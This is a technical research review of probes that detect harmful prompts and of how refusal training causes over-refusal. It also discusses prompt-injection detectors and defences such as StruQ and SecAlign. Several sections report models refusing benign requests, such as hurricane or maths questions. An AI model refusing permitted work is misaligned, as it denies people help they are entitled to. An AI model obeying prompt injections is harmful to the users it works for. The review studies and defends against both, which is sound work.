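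### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single harmful dataset. More varied training might force a probe to ignore patterns specific to any one dataset. Fomin (2026) tried this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Besides harmful requests, the malicious class includes jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other text that a model reads while working for someone else.

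Ordinary cross-validation divides all the data into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the remaining one, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. The table gives AUCs for linear probes on four models.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
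| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

An AUC of 0.912 is much worse than 0.996 but far above chance, even though each probe was trained without data from the dataset it was tested on. The 0.912 may understate how well each probe ranks prompts, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset and the pooled AUC compares their scores as if they were on the same scale.

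The result provides little evidence about openly harmful requests, however, because AdvBench and HarmBench supply only 920 of the roughly 49,000 malicious samples. The probes also performed very differently on the two datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, whose 400 prompts in this study included some with added context. When Fomin removed both datasets from training, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, so much of the probe's success on each dataset had depended on training on the other.

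Detection also depended on the token position at which the model was read. Reading at the last template marker raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails. A poor result at one position therefore doesn't rule out a better one a few tokens later.

### Do dataset shortcuts cause the drop?

The probes may have learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious samples and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset often reveals the label. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify a sample's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the hidden states, and with 96.6% accuracy from features computed by a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time.

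To see whether the probe used such cues, Fomin checked how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing from training. Let w(j) be the weight of feature j after training on everything and w(j, −i) its weight after training without dataset i. The retention of the feature is

r(j) = minimum over i of w(j, −i) / w(j)

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means that its importance came from one dataset, and a negative retention means that it switched between indicating harmful and benign prompts when a dataset was left out. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts.

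Removing all 14 features changed the leave-one-dataset-out AUC by only about 0.001. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and explicitly doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, though the paper could easily be cited as if it did.

Seven standard remedies also failed. They included reweighting datasets or attack types, balancing the classes, and training the classifier so that a second classifier could not predict the source dataset from its features. The remedies changed overall performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions must have carried information that the probe used.

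Fomin takes this as a sign that dataset identity and maliciousness partly share the same directions. But some sharing is unavoidable with this data because 11 datasets contain only one class, so even a perfect harm direction would help identify a sample's source. The overlap could therefore occur whether the probe tracks style or harm.

A new dataset changes the content of the prompts as well as their wording. When the left-out set contains attempts to extract a password, the probe is tested on a kind of attack that is rare or absent in its training data. Part of the drop may come from this new content. The leave-one-dataset-out test gives a realistic estimate of performance on new sources, but it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of wording.

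### Commands and statements

Grammatical form is one stylistic feature that might be mistaken for harm. Harmful test prompts are mostly commands, and refusals and helpful answers differ in form too. An informal experiment posted on an online forum tried to measure the effect of form with 20 sets of four sentences. One set had a command to write a tutorial on making a candle, a statement about how candles are made, and a matching command and statement about a bomb.

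The experiment scored all 80 sentences along a direction in each of nine models, from an 82-million-parameter model to Llama-3.1-8B. It measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to that factor as a share of itself plus the unexplained variation. This share averaged 0.638 for command versus statement and 0.083 for harmful versus neutral. In 77% of the sets, the neutral sentence scored higher than the harmful one.

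These figures are weak evidence about harm probes because the direction came from 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful prompts. It may mostly reflect how people phrase refusals and agreements.

A follow-up used harmful and neutral commands instead, and form still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006. But the method has a problem. For each pair, the experiment took the difference between the two hidden states, and then used PCA to find the main direction among these differences. Suppose the difference for pair i is

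d(i) = s + e(i)

where s is a shift that harm produces in every pair and e(i) is specific to the pair. PCA in its usual form first subtracts the average difference, which removes s. The remaining direction describes how the pairs differ from one another. If the experiment used this form, it discarded the harm signal that it was looking for. A simple mean of the differences would have kept it.

The forum experiment is therefore a good reason to control for grammatical form, but it is weak evidence that models lack a direction for harm. Benchmarks made up almost entirely of commands can't show whether a probe would detect the same harmful aim in a statement.

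### A failed probe and missing information

A probe's failure on unfamiliar prompts doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information, because the probe may have learned to rely on style even though a clear harm signal was also available.

In Llorente-Saguer's Gemma 3 results, a harm direction fitted to the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a 1% false-positive rate, while a direction fitted to the chat version itself caught 75.1%. The information needed to detect harmful prompts was still present, but training the model as an assistant had rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees.

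Training data can make a similar difference. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect injected instructions in what an agent reads. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. In the usual evaluation, a classifier given only seven numbers describing text lengths and position in the conversation reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 without examining the model. The standard probes flagged a median 80% of "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the injection.

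Kale and Vishwanath then added hard negatives, which are benign training examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. They used clean versions of the training attacks and harmless notices in the same format as an attack. The table compares the same type of classifier trained with and without these hard negatives, on applications seen during training. The figures are medians over six models.

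| | Standard training data | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% |
| Successful attacks caught | 91% | 95% |

The hidden states had not changed, so missing information can't have caused the earlier false alarms. The first two rows use the default threshold, and the third uses a threshold set on normal traffic. False alarms also fell in applications absent from the probe's training data, but at the default threshold the probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89%. The hard negatives also improved a text-only filter. The experiment explains why probes fail, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain more information than the text.

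Training on hard negatives doesn't always eliminate false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 hard negatives to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. False alarms disappeared on test prompts that followed similar templates but persisted on prompts from outside sources. The detectors may have learned only the style of the new examples.

### A malicious direction across sources

David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026) gives more direct evidence that some information carries over between datasets. For each of nine datasets containing malicious prompts, they computed the mean difference between malicious and benign hidden states using malicious prompts from the other datasets. They then tested whether this direction separated the left-out malicious prompts from a shared pool of benign ones. The average AUC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B.

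For Gemma-4-12B, the AUC was only 0.74. The directions from different sources were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. When David and Fomin added a short text after the prompt and read the hidden state at the end of that text, the AUC rose to about 0.93. This happened with any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, so asking the model to classify the prompt doesn't explain the rise. With the classification instructions, the cosine similarity between the directions from different sources rose to 0.90.

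Asking for a classification did make a difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction was already good. The table shows the trained probes' results on HarmBench, which was left out of training.

| Text added after the prompt | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 24.2% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.884 | 20.8% |
| Classify it as A or B | 0.900 | 4.5% |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | 0.911 | 44.8% |

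Meaningless labels improved the overall ranking almost as much as "malicious" and "benign" did, but only the meaningful labels raised detection at a strict threshold. David and Fomin can't say why a request to classify helps. It might make every property of a prompt easier to read, or it might activate what the model has learned about safety. They suggest trying the same instructions with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task.

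These results are good evidence that probes learn more than the habits of single datasets. A direction computed from several sources also worked on another source, and a few extra tokens made a weak signal much clearer. But each test changed only the source of the malicious prompts. The benign pool stayed the same, and its prompts weren't matched to the malicious ones in topic or form. A direction could transfer because attacks from different sources share stylistic features that ordinary prompts lack. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

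Wang and colleagues also asked three of their chat models directly to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The models were at least 96.5% accurate on AdvBench, HarmBench and two benign sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but that probes fail to use this understanding. But they also argue that classifiers based on word counts do nearly as well on such data. The informative test would have been to ask the models about the rewritten prompts, such as the one about making bread.

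In a harder version of this test, *The Entanglement Wall* gave Qwen2.5-32B pairs of requests on the same topic and asked which one was harmful. The model chose correctly in both orders for 144 of 151 pairs. A probe on its hidden states, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, had an AUC of only 0.824 on the same requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing between two requests is easier than judging one alone, but the model could draw a distinction that the probe often missed.

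### Results on matched pairs

Matched pairs come closest to separating harm from wording. *The Entanglement Wall* has 450 of them and uses 70 in its main test. Each pair contains a request for help with a harmful act and a similar request for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and the study's author reviewed and labelled each one.

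Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the easy comparison of AdvBench with XSTest's safe prompts. The table shows how these probes and other classifiers did on the 70 pairs. Ranges cover different models or text features.

| Input | Training data | AUC on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word or character sequences | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535–0.567 |
| Hidden states | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 |
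| Hidden states | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.943–0.974 |
| Word or character sequences | Other matched pairs | 0.954–0.955 |
| Sentence embeddings | Other matched pairs | 0.908 |
| Hidden states | Other matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 |

The first two rows suggest that ordinary probes rely partly on wording and partly on something else. Classifiers given only the text fell almost to chance once topic and form no longer indicated which requests were harmful. The probes also fell but stayed well above chance, scoring the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs.

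That remaining signal was not enough for a usable filter. At thresholds set on AdvBench, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Three other types of classifier with the same training flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

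The third row is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. These classifiers were trained, and their thresholds set, on a larger and more varied collection with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, which did not include the matched pairs. They also gave less weight to directions in which prompts vary for reasons other than harm. They caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The study gives no result for a text-only classifier trained on the same collection, and the better training data might have helped that classifier as well.

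The last three rows make the result harder to interpret. When trained on other matched pairs, word-based classifiers did almost as well as hidden-state classifiers. In a separate analysis of three models, adding a hidden-state classifier's predictions to a text-based classifier didn't improve its ranking. The pairs evidently still contain verbal clues, perhaps because requests for legitimate work tend to include words such as "analyse" or "authorised".

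An automated review supports this suspicion. A separate language model reproduced 94% of the labels on individual requests, so the labels are fairly sound. It classified 93% of the pairs as sharing a topic but only 72% as similar in form, so matching by hand evidently left many differences in phrasing.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would have to use requests whose wording gives no clue to whether they are harmful. One way is to build sets of four requests in which every word or phrase appears equally often in harmful and harmless requests. The following set is an invented example.

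| | "How do I help ...?" | "How do I stop ...?" |
|---|---|---|
| my neighbour escaping a fire | Harmless | Harmful |
| a burglar escaping the police | Harmful | Harmless |

Neither "help" nor "burglar" indicates harm here, because each occurs once on either side. Suppose a word-based classifier gives each request the sum of a score a for the verb and a score b for the rest. The two harmful requests then have a total of

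[a(stop) + b(neighbour)] + [a(help) + b(burglar)]

The two harmless requests have the same total score as the two harmful ones. If one harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, the other harmful request must score lower than the other harmless one by the same amount, so the AUC within the set is always 0.5. Only a classifier that responds to the combination of verb and object can do better.

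Researchers would need many such sets across different kinds of harm, written as questions, commands and statements. They would train classifiers on some topics and sentence forms and test them on others, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising word combinations. XSTest partly meets this need with pairs of nearly identical safe and unsafe prompts, and probes have beaten text-only classifiers on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. But each XSTest pair changes one or two words, so a classifier can gain an advantage by learning that "person" is more alarming than "process", which the balanced design would prevent.

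The experiment should test two probes, because the dispute involves two questions. The first probe, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca and then applied to the balanced sets without retraining, would show whether the separation reported in earlier studies reflects harm. The second, trained on the balanced sets, would show whether the hidden states encode the difference between harmful and benign prompts at all.

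If both probes did well, the usual separation would largely reflect harm. If only the second did, information about harm would be present, but earlier studies would mostly have measured wording. If neither did, even with more training data, other layers and curved boundaries, the model would probably not represent harm in a form that probes can use. The results on the 70 pairs fall between the first two outcomes. Ordinary probes kept some of their ability to separate harmful from benign prompts, and better training restored most of what they had lost, though verbal clues left in the pairs may explain part of that gain.

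## What overlap does to refusal training

Developers usually train a model to refuse by giving it harmful prompts paired with refusals. Like a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, the model can learn to refuse based on any feature that distinguishes the harmful prompts, including topics and phrases that also occur in harmless requests. The training data can therefore cause over-refusal even when every label is correct.

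### How refusal spreads

Most training recipes add benign prompts with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(benign prompt, answer)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, which falls as the model gives the target reply a higher probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone, and at α = 0.2 each benign example counts four times as much as each harmful one.

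A small invented model shows why the benign examples may not contain the refusals. Suppose it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where

score = a·h + b·w + c

The feature h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for others. The feature w is 1 for requests with the topic and phrasing typical of harmful training prompts. Both features are 1 in all the harmful training prompts and 0 in all the everyday ones. If training gives the harmful prompts a score of 4 and the everyday ones a score of −4, then c = −4 and a + b = 8. The data don't determine how to divide the 8 between a and b. Gradient descent starting from zero raises a and b equally, because the two features always occur together, so each ends at 4.

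This model gets only 2% of its training prompts wrong. But a borderline prompt, with w = 1 and h = 0, gets a score of 0, so the model refuses it half the time. Adding borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data will reduce these refusals, because they force b towards 0 and a towards 8. Since w is 0 in all everyday prompts, adding more of them won't help.

In a real model, the corresponding quantity is the similarity between gradients. The gradient for an example lists how its loss changes with each of the model's weights. Let g(harm) be the average gradient for harmful prompts with refusals, and let g(refuse) and g(help) be the gradients for one borderline prompt when the target is a refusal or a helpful answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* derives the effect of a small training step of size η on the harmful prompts:

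change in preference for refusing ≈ η [g(refuse) − g(help)] · g(harm)

The model's preference for refusal is the log of the ratio between the refusal's probability and the helpful answer's. In Llama-2-7B, g(harm) was more similar to g(refuse) than to g(help), so training on harmful prompts also pushed the model towards refusing borderline ones.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how refusal spreads beyond harmful prompts during training. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful and borderline prompts rose together, and the refusal rate for borderline prompts passed 20%. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

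### The role of the refusal sentence

Some of the gradient similarity probably comes from the replies, because refusals to different requests use much the same words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the replies. They trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts. In one version, each reply to a harmful prompt opened with a stock refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request, while in another it gave only the explanation.

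Without the refusal sentence, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 71% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Average compliance on four harder safety benchmarks was about the same, at 20% against 21%. Overlap between prompts can't fully explain over-refusal, because both versions used the same prompts. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation also cut XSTest compliance, to 44%, so a uniform opening seems to increase over-refusal even when it doesn't express a refusal.

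A further experiment by Kim and Kim is good causal evidence that refusal can attach to a word that harmful and benign prompts share. They added the refusal sentence only to the 51 or so training replies whose prompts contained a chosen word, then tested 50 benign questions containing that word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with benign "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or higher when they added the sentence for any of four other words. "Drug" and "steal" showed the same pattern, with drops of 10 and 12 points. The evidence is weaker for "kill" and "money". Compliance for "kill" fell by only three questions. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they added the sentence for any other word, so most of that drop wasn't specific to "money".

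### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues studied larger pieces of shared content. They call what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harm is removed a "refusal trigger". To extract it, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in the prompt, then rewrite the prompt to remove the harm while keeping those events and changing as little as possible. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewrite, they discarded it and repeated the extraction.

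One harmful prompt is about how to force open a locked office filing cabinet and steal confidential papers. Its trigger is about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes only the phrasing and keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one element, here "legally". Level 3 may drop any of them, and here the rewording leaves out the cabinet and is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

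The table shows how often Llama-3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses, refused these harmless prompts before and after refusal training.

| Prompt | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The results at α = 1 are unsurprising, since that model saw no examples of answering. At α = 0.2, paraphrasing lowered refusals by less than a point, while removing content lowered them by up to 26 points. The model apparently based its refusals more on the objects and actions in a request than on its exact wording. Llama 2, trained with a variant in which each refusal follows a few agreeable words, showed a similar decline at α = 0.2, from 67% to 32%.

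Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in hidden states. They trained Llama 2 at α = 1 and gave it everyday queries from the Koala set. For each query, they found the most similar triggers by the cosine similarity of last-token hidden states, averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onwards. The queries the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the queries it answered, whether the researchers used the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20.

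They conclude that closeness to triggers drives refusal, but the model's tendency to refuse could also explain the closeness. They measured similarity after training, when the model refused 95% of the triggers. Late hidden states at the end of a prompt often reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so two prompts it is about to refuse would look alike for that reason alone. Measuring similarity before training and using it to predict later refusals would avoid this problem.

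Other evidence complicates the idea that over-refused prompts lie close to harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the refusal direction at layer 11 cleanly separated refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones, but the over-refused prompts lay among the answered ones.

### Matching the benign examples to the harmful ones

If a model learns during training to associate harmless content with refusal, training it on helpful answers to the same content should weaken that association. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 general Alpaca examples with 248 benign examples built from the triggers. The table gives their results for Llama-3-Uncensored.

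| Test set | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign prompts refused* | | | |
| Koala | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| School mathematics (GSM-8k) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| *Attacks that succeeded* | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
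| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal and modestly reduced safety. Every refusal rate in the table is higher than before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level. The trained model still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

Both kinds of result depend on a keyword search. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and an attack counts as successful if the reply contains no such phrase. A refusal that uses different wording therefore counts as a successful attack, so the rise on SorryBench from 1.36% to 7.95% may include refusals that the search missed.

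The Alpaca version is also an unusually weak comparison. It refused nearly all school mathematics problems, despite training on thousands of ordinary instructions. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a similar amount of Alpaca data, and their model answered 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The Koala result also raises a doubt about the trigger experiment. A model that refuses 57% of everyday queries may refuse many reworded triggers because it refuses prompts of all kinds, regardless of what the triggers share with harmful prompts.

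A smaller experiment gives better evidence that it matters how closely the benign examples match the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues built the benign examples from less similar rewordings, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% for level 2 and 60% for level 3, about the same as with Alpaca. Attack success on SorryBench fell to between 3% and 5%. Even a slight drop in similarity removed most of the benefit, which suggests that developers would need benign counterparts for each kind of harmful prompt they train on.

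How much safety is lost also depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, in which a rule scores the model's own replies, training on the matched examples lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 98% to 57% but raised attack success on SorryBench from 8% to 25%.

Collecting good answers to borderline prompts is harder than collecting the prompts, which methods such as RASS can find automatically. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests wrapped as jailbreaks and takes the answers from the model itself. It samples four replies to each prompt and keeps the prompt if at least one isn't a refusal. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 17.5% of replies were refusals, and the procedure kept 91% of prompts. It would have kept over 99.9% if refusals had been spread evenly across prompts. It discarded the 9% that the model refused all four times, which are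 the prompts the model most needs training on.

### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues try to separate borderline and harmful prompts before refusal training begins. Their method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), adds a short first stage that changes the hidden states directly. It uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues. Let s be the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two prompts at a middle layer. With their settings, the loss for each prompt simplifies to

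L = log{1 + Σ(same class) exp(16 [0.75 − s]₊²) × Σ(other class) exp(16 [s − 0.25]₊²)}

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss falls as prompts of the same class approach a similarity of 0.75 and prompts of different classes fall towards 0.25. It puts most weight on the worst cases. A borderline and a harmful prompt with a similarity of 0.9 contribute about 860 to the second sum, while a pair at 0.3 contributes 1.04. A small extra term helps preserve the model's general abilities, and the layers after the chosen one stay fixed.

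The second stage is ordinary refusal training. The table compares DCR with refusal training alone and with refusal training on data that also includes XSTest's safe prompts paired with helpful answers. The first three columns of results show the share of benign prompts answered, and the last shows the share of replies to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe.

| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | Safe replies |
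|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal training | 73% | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | With XSTest answers | 75% | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| | DCR | 98% | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training | 66% | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| | With XSTest answers | 74% | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| | DCR | 93% | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 79% | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| | With XSTest answers | 84% | 59% | 87% | 91% |
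| | DCR | 93% | 85% | 92% | 91% |

DCR reduced over-refusal in all three models, and safety fell by at most two points. The XSTest scores mean little because its prompts were used in DCR training, but the models also improved on OR-Bench and OKTest, whose prompts were not. The paper reports two OR-Bench scores for the smallest model under the same settings, 83% in the main results and 93% elsewhere. DCR also caused some loss of general ability. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

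To explain the gains, Lu and colleagues measured how much training on one prompt changes the first word of the reply to another. This coupling between harmful and borderline prompts stayed high throughout ordinary refusal training, and the contrastive stage lowered it substantially. But they measured it on XSTest, whose borderline prompts DCR had just trained on, so the result doesn't show that new borderline prompts also moved away from harmful ones.

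The proof that contrastive training must lower the coupling has a gap. It shows that one quantity is at most a certain average, and that this average is at least as large as the hidden-state similarity. These two bounds don't imply the proof's conclusion that the quantity is at most the similarity. The support for DCR therefore comes from the experiments.

The contrastive stage may also have separated XSTest from HH-RLHF partly by style, since XSTest's short, handwritten questions read differently from HH-RLHF's prompts. The later refusal training takes its harmful prompts from HH-RLHF too, so a separation by style would stop refusals of those prompts from spreading to prompts that look different.

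*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* retested DCR on Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models, using 200 harmful, 200 benign and 100 borderline examples. It compared DCR with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of examples, including borderline prompts paired with answers. DCR scored 3 to 7 points better on OR-Bench-Hard in all three models. On four other over-refusal tests, it did worse in 8 of 12 comparisons, and its safety score on JailbreakBench was 2 to 7 points lower. These results come from the developers of a rival method, but they suggest that much of DCR's advantage disappears when borderline prompts make up a fifth of the fine-tuning data, rather than about 1% as in the original comparison.

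### Defences against prompt injection

Training against prompt injection can produce similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore injected instructions. In the training data, attacks usually come late in the prompt, contain stock phrases and cover few topics, so the paper tested harmless prompts with each of these features.

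The prompts that tested the effect of position each combined two unrelated multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The table shows how often each question went unanswered.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
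| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer from it, so these may not all be refusals. The Llama figures are also hard to interpret because those prompts put the second question in a slot for outside data, where the defences are supposed to make the model ignore instructions. The Mistral results are better evidence of a shortcut, because both questions were part of the user's own request.

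The evidence on alarming words is weaker. Li and colleagues gave the models 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, and asked whether each prompt was an injection. They report that such words raise the false refusal rate by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from a separate filter rather than a fine-tuned model. Three of the four fine-tuned models flagged more of these prompts than the original models did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral with SecAlign, flagged none.

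They also report that accuracy fell on unfamiliar topics. But in five of six cases, the figures match the averages from their two-question test, so these figures probably reflect position again. They suggest that future work add benign examples that resemble attacks. Kale and Vishwanath did this for probes, using hard negatives, and false alarms fell sharply.

### Did the boundary move, or did the groups separate?

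A remedy can reduce over-refusal in three ways, which the invented model above illustrates. The first is to shift the boundary. Lowering c from −4 to −6 cuts refusals of borderline prompts from 50% to 12%, but it also cuts refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 88%. The second is to turn the boundary so that it follows harm instead of topic. Changing the weights from a = b = 4 to a = 8 and b = 0 does this, and refusals of harmful prompts stay at 98%. Both of these leave the prompts where they are. The third would change the features themselves to move harmful and borderline prompts further apart.

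Refusal rates alone can reveal whether the boundary merely moved. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),  c′ = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and F is the share of benign ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals distinguish the two groups better, and a lower c′ means that it refuses more readily overall. (The paper uses c for c′.) A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 30% of benign ones has a d′ of 2.17, as does one that refuses 84% and 12%, so going from one to the other shifts only the boundary.

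Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, for 13 models. In all 13, c′ was lower under instructions that stressed refusal (average 0.30) than under instructions that stressed answering (average 0.55). Effects on d′ were smaller and varied in direction between models. Instructions therefore mostly move the boundary. The sample included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each of these answered only 28 to 30 requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three fixes that need no retraining, such as telling the model to ignore an alarming word. All three raised compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts, which also fits a moved boundary.

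The same formula gives a mixed answer for the results on refusal triggers. The values below are for Llama-3-Uncensored, and the JailbreakBench row includes the usual small correction for rates of 0% or 100%.

| Benign and harmful prompts | d′ before training | d′ with Alpaca | d′ with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala and SorryBench | 0.58 | 2.03 | 2.21 |
| JailbreakBench, both halves | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.67 |
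| OR-Bench-Hard and SorryBench | −0.11 | −0.76 | 1.18 |

Replacing Alpaca with matched examples mainly moved the refusal boundary on everyday queries, but on prompts closer to harmful ones it helped the model tell harmful prompts from benign ones. The JailbreakBench row is the most informative because its harmful and benign prompts share topics. If the same drop in benign refusals had come only from moving the boundary, about 15% of the harmful requests would have succeeded instead of 3%. The negative value for Alpaca means the model refused OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts slightly more often than SorryBench's harmful ones.

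DCR also did more than move the boundary. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 71%. If scores follow normal curves and safe replies are treated as refusals, a pure shift of that size would have cut safe replies to harmful prompts from 95% to about 75%, but they fell only to 94%. However, these openly harmful prompts may lie so far from the boundary that even a large shift would barely affect them. Pairs of near-identical harmful and harmless prompts would give a better test.

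A higher d′ doesn't show that hidden states have separated, because rotating the boundary also raises it. Changing hidden states doesn't always separate harmful prompts from benign ones either. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) trains a model to move each over-refused prompt along the refusal direction just far enough for the model to answer. If harmful prompts moved by the same amount, the effect would be the same as moving the boundary. Zhang and colleagues instead train the hidden states of borderline prompts to resemble those of benign ones, and HARC's coupling loss raises two signals on harmful prompts while lowering them on harmless ones. These methods can separate the groups, but only if the change carries over to prompts outside the training data.

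Researchers could test this by taking matched pairs from sources not used in training, fitting new probes to the hidden states before and after the remedy, and comparing the probes' accuracy with d′.

| What the remedy did | d′ of the model's refusals | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the boundary | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Turned the boundary | Higher | Unchanged |
| Pulled the groups apart | Higher | Higher |

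*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* provides some indirect evidence. Its method, GOAL, combines a contrastive loss with a change to the training updates. For borderline prompts, it removes the part of each gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the contrastive loss alone raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by 3 to 7 points, and the gradient change alone raised it by 6 to 11. Together they raised it by 11 to 14 points, while JailbreakBench safety scores stayed the same or rose by a point. Much of the benefit came without a loss that explicitly separates harmful and borderline prompts, although the gradient change could have separated them indirectly.

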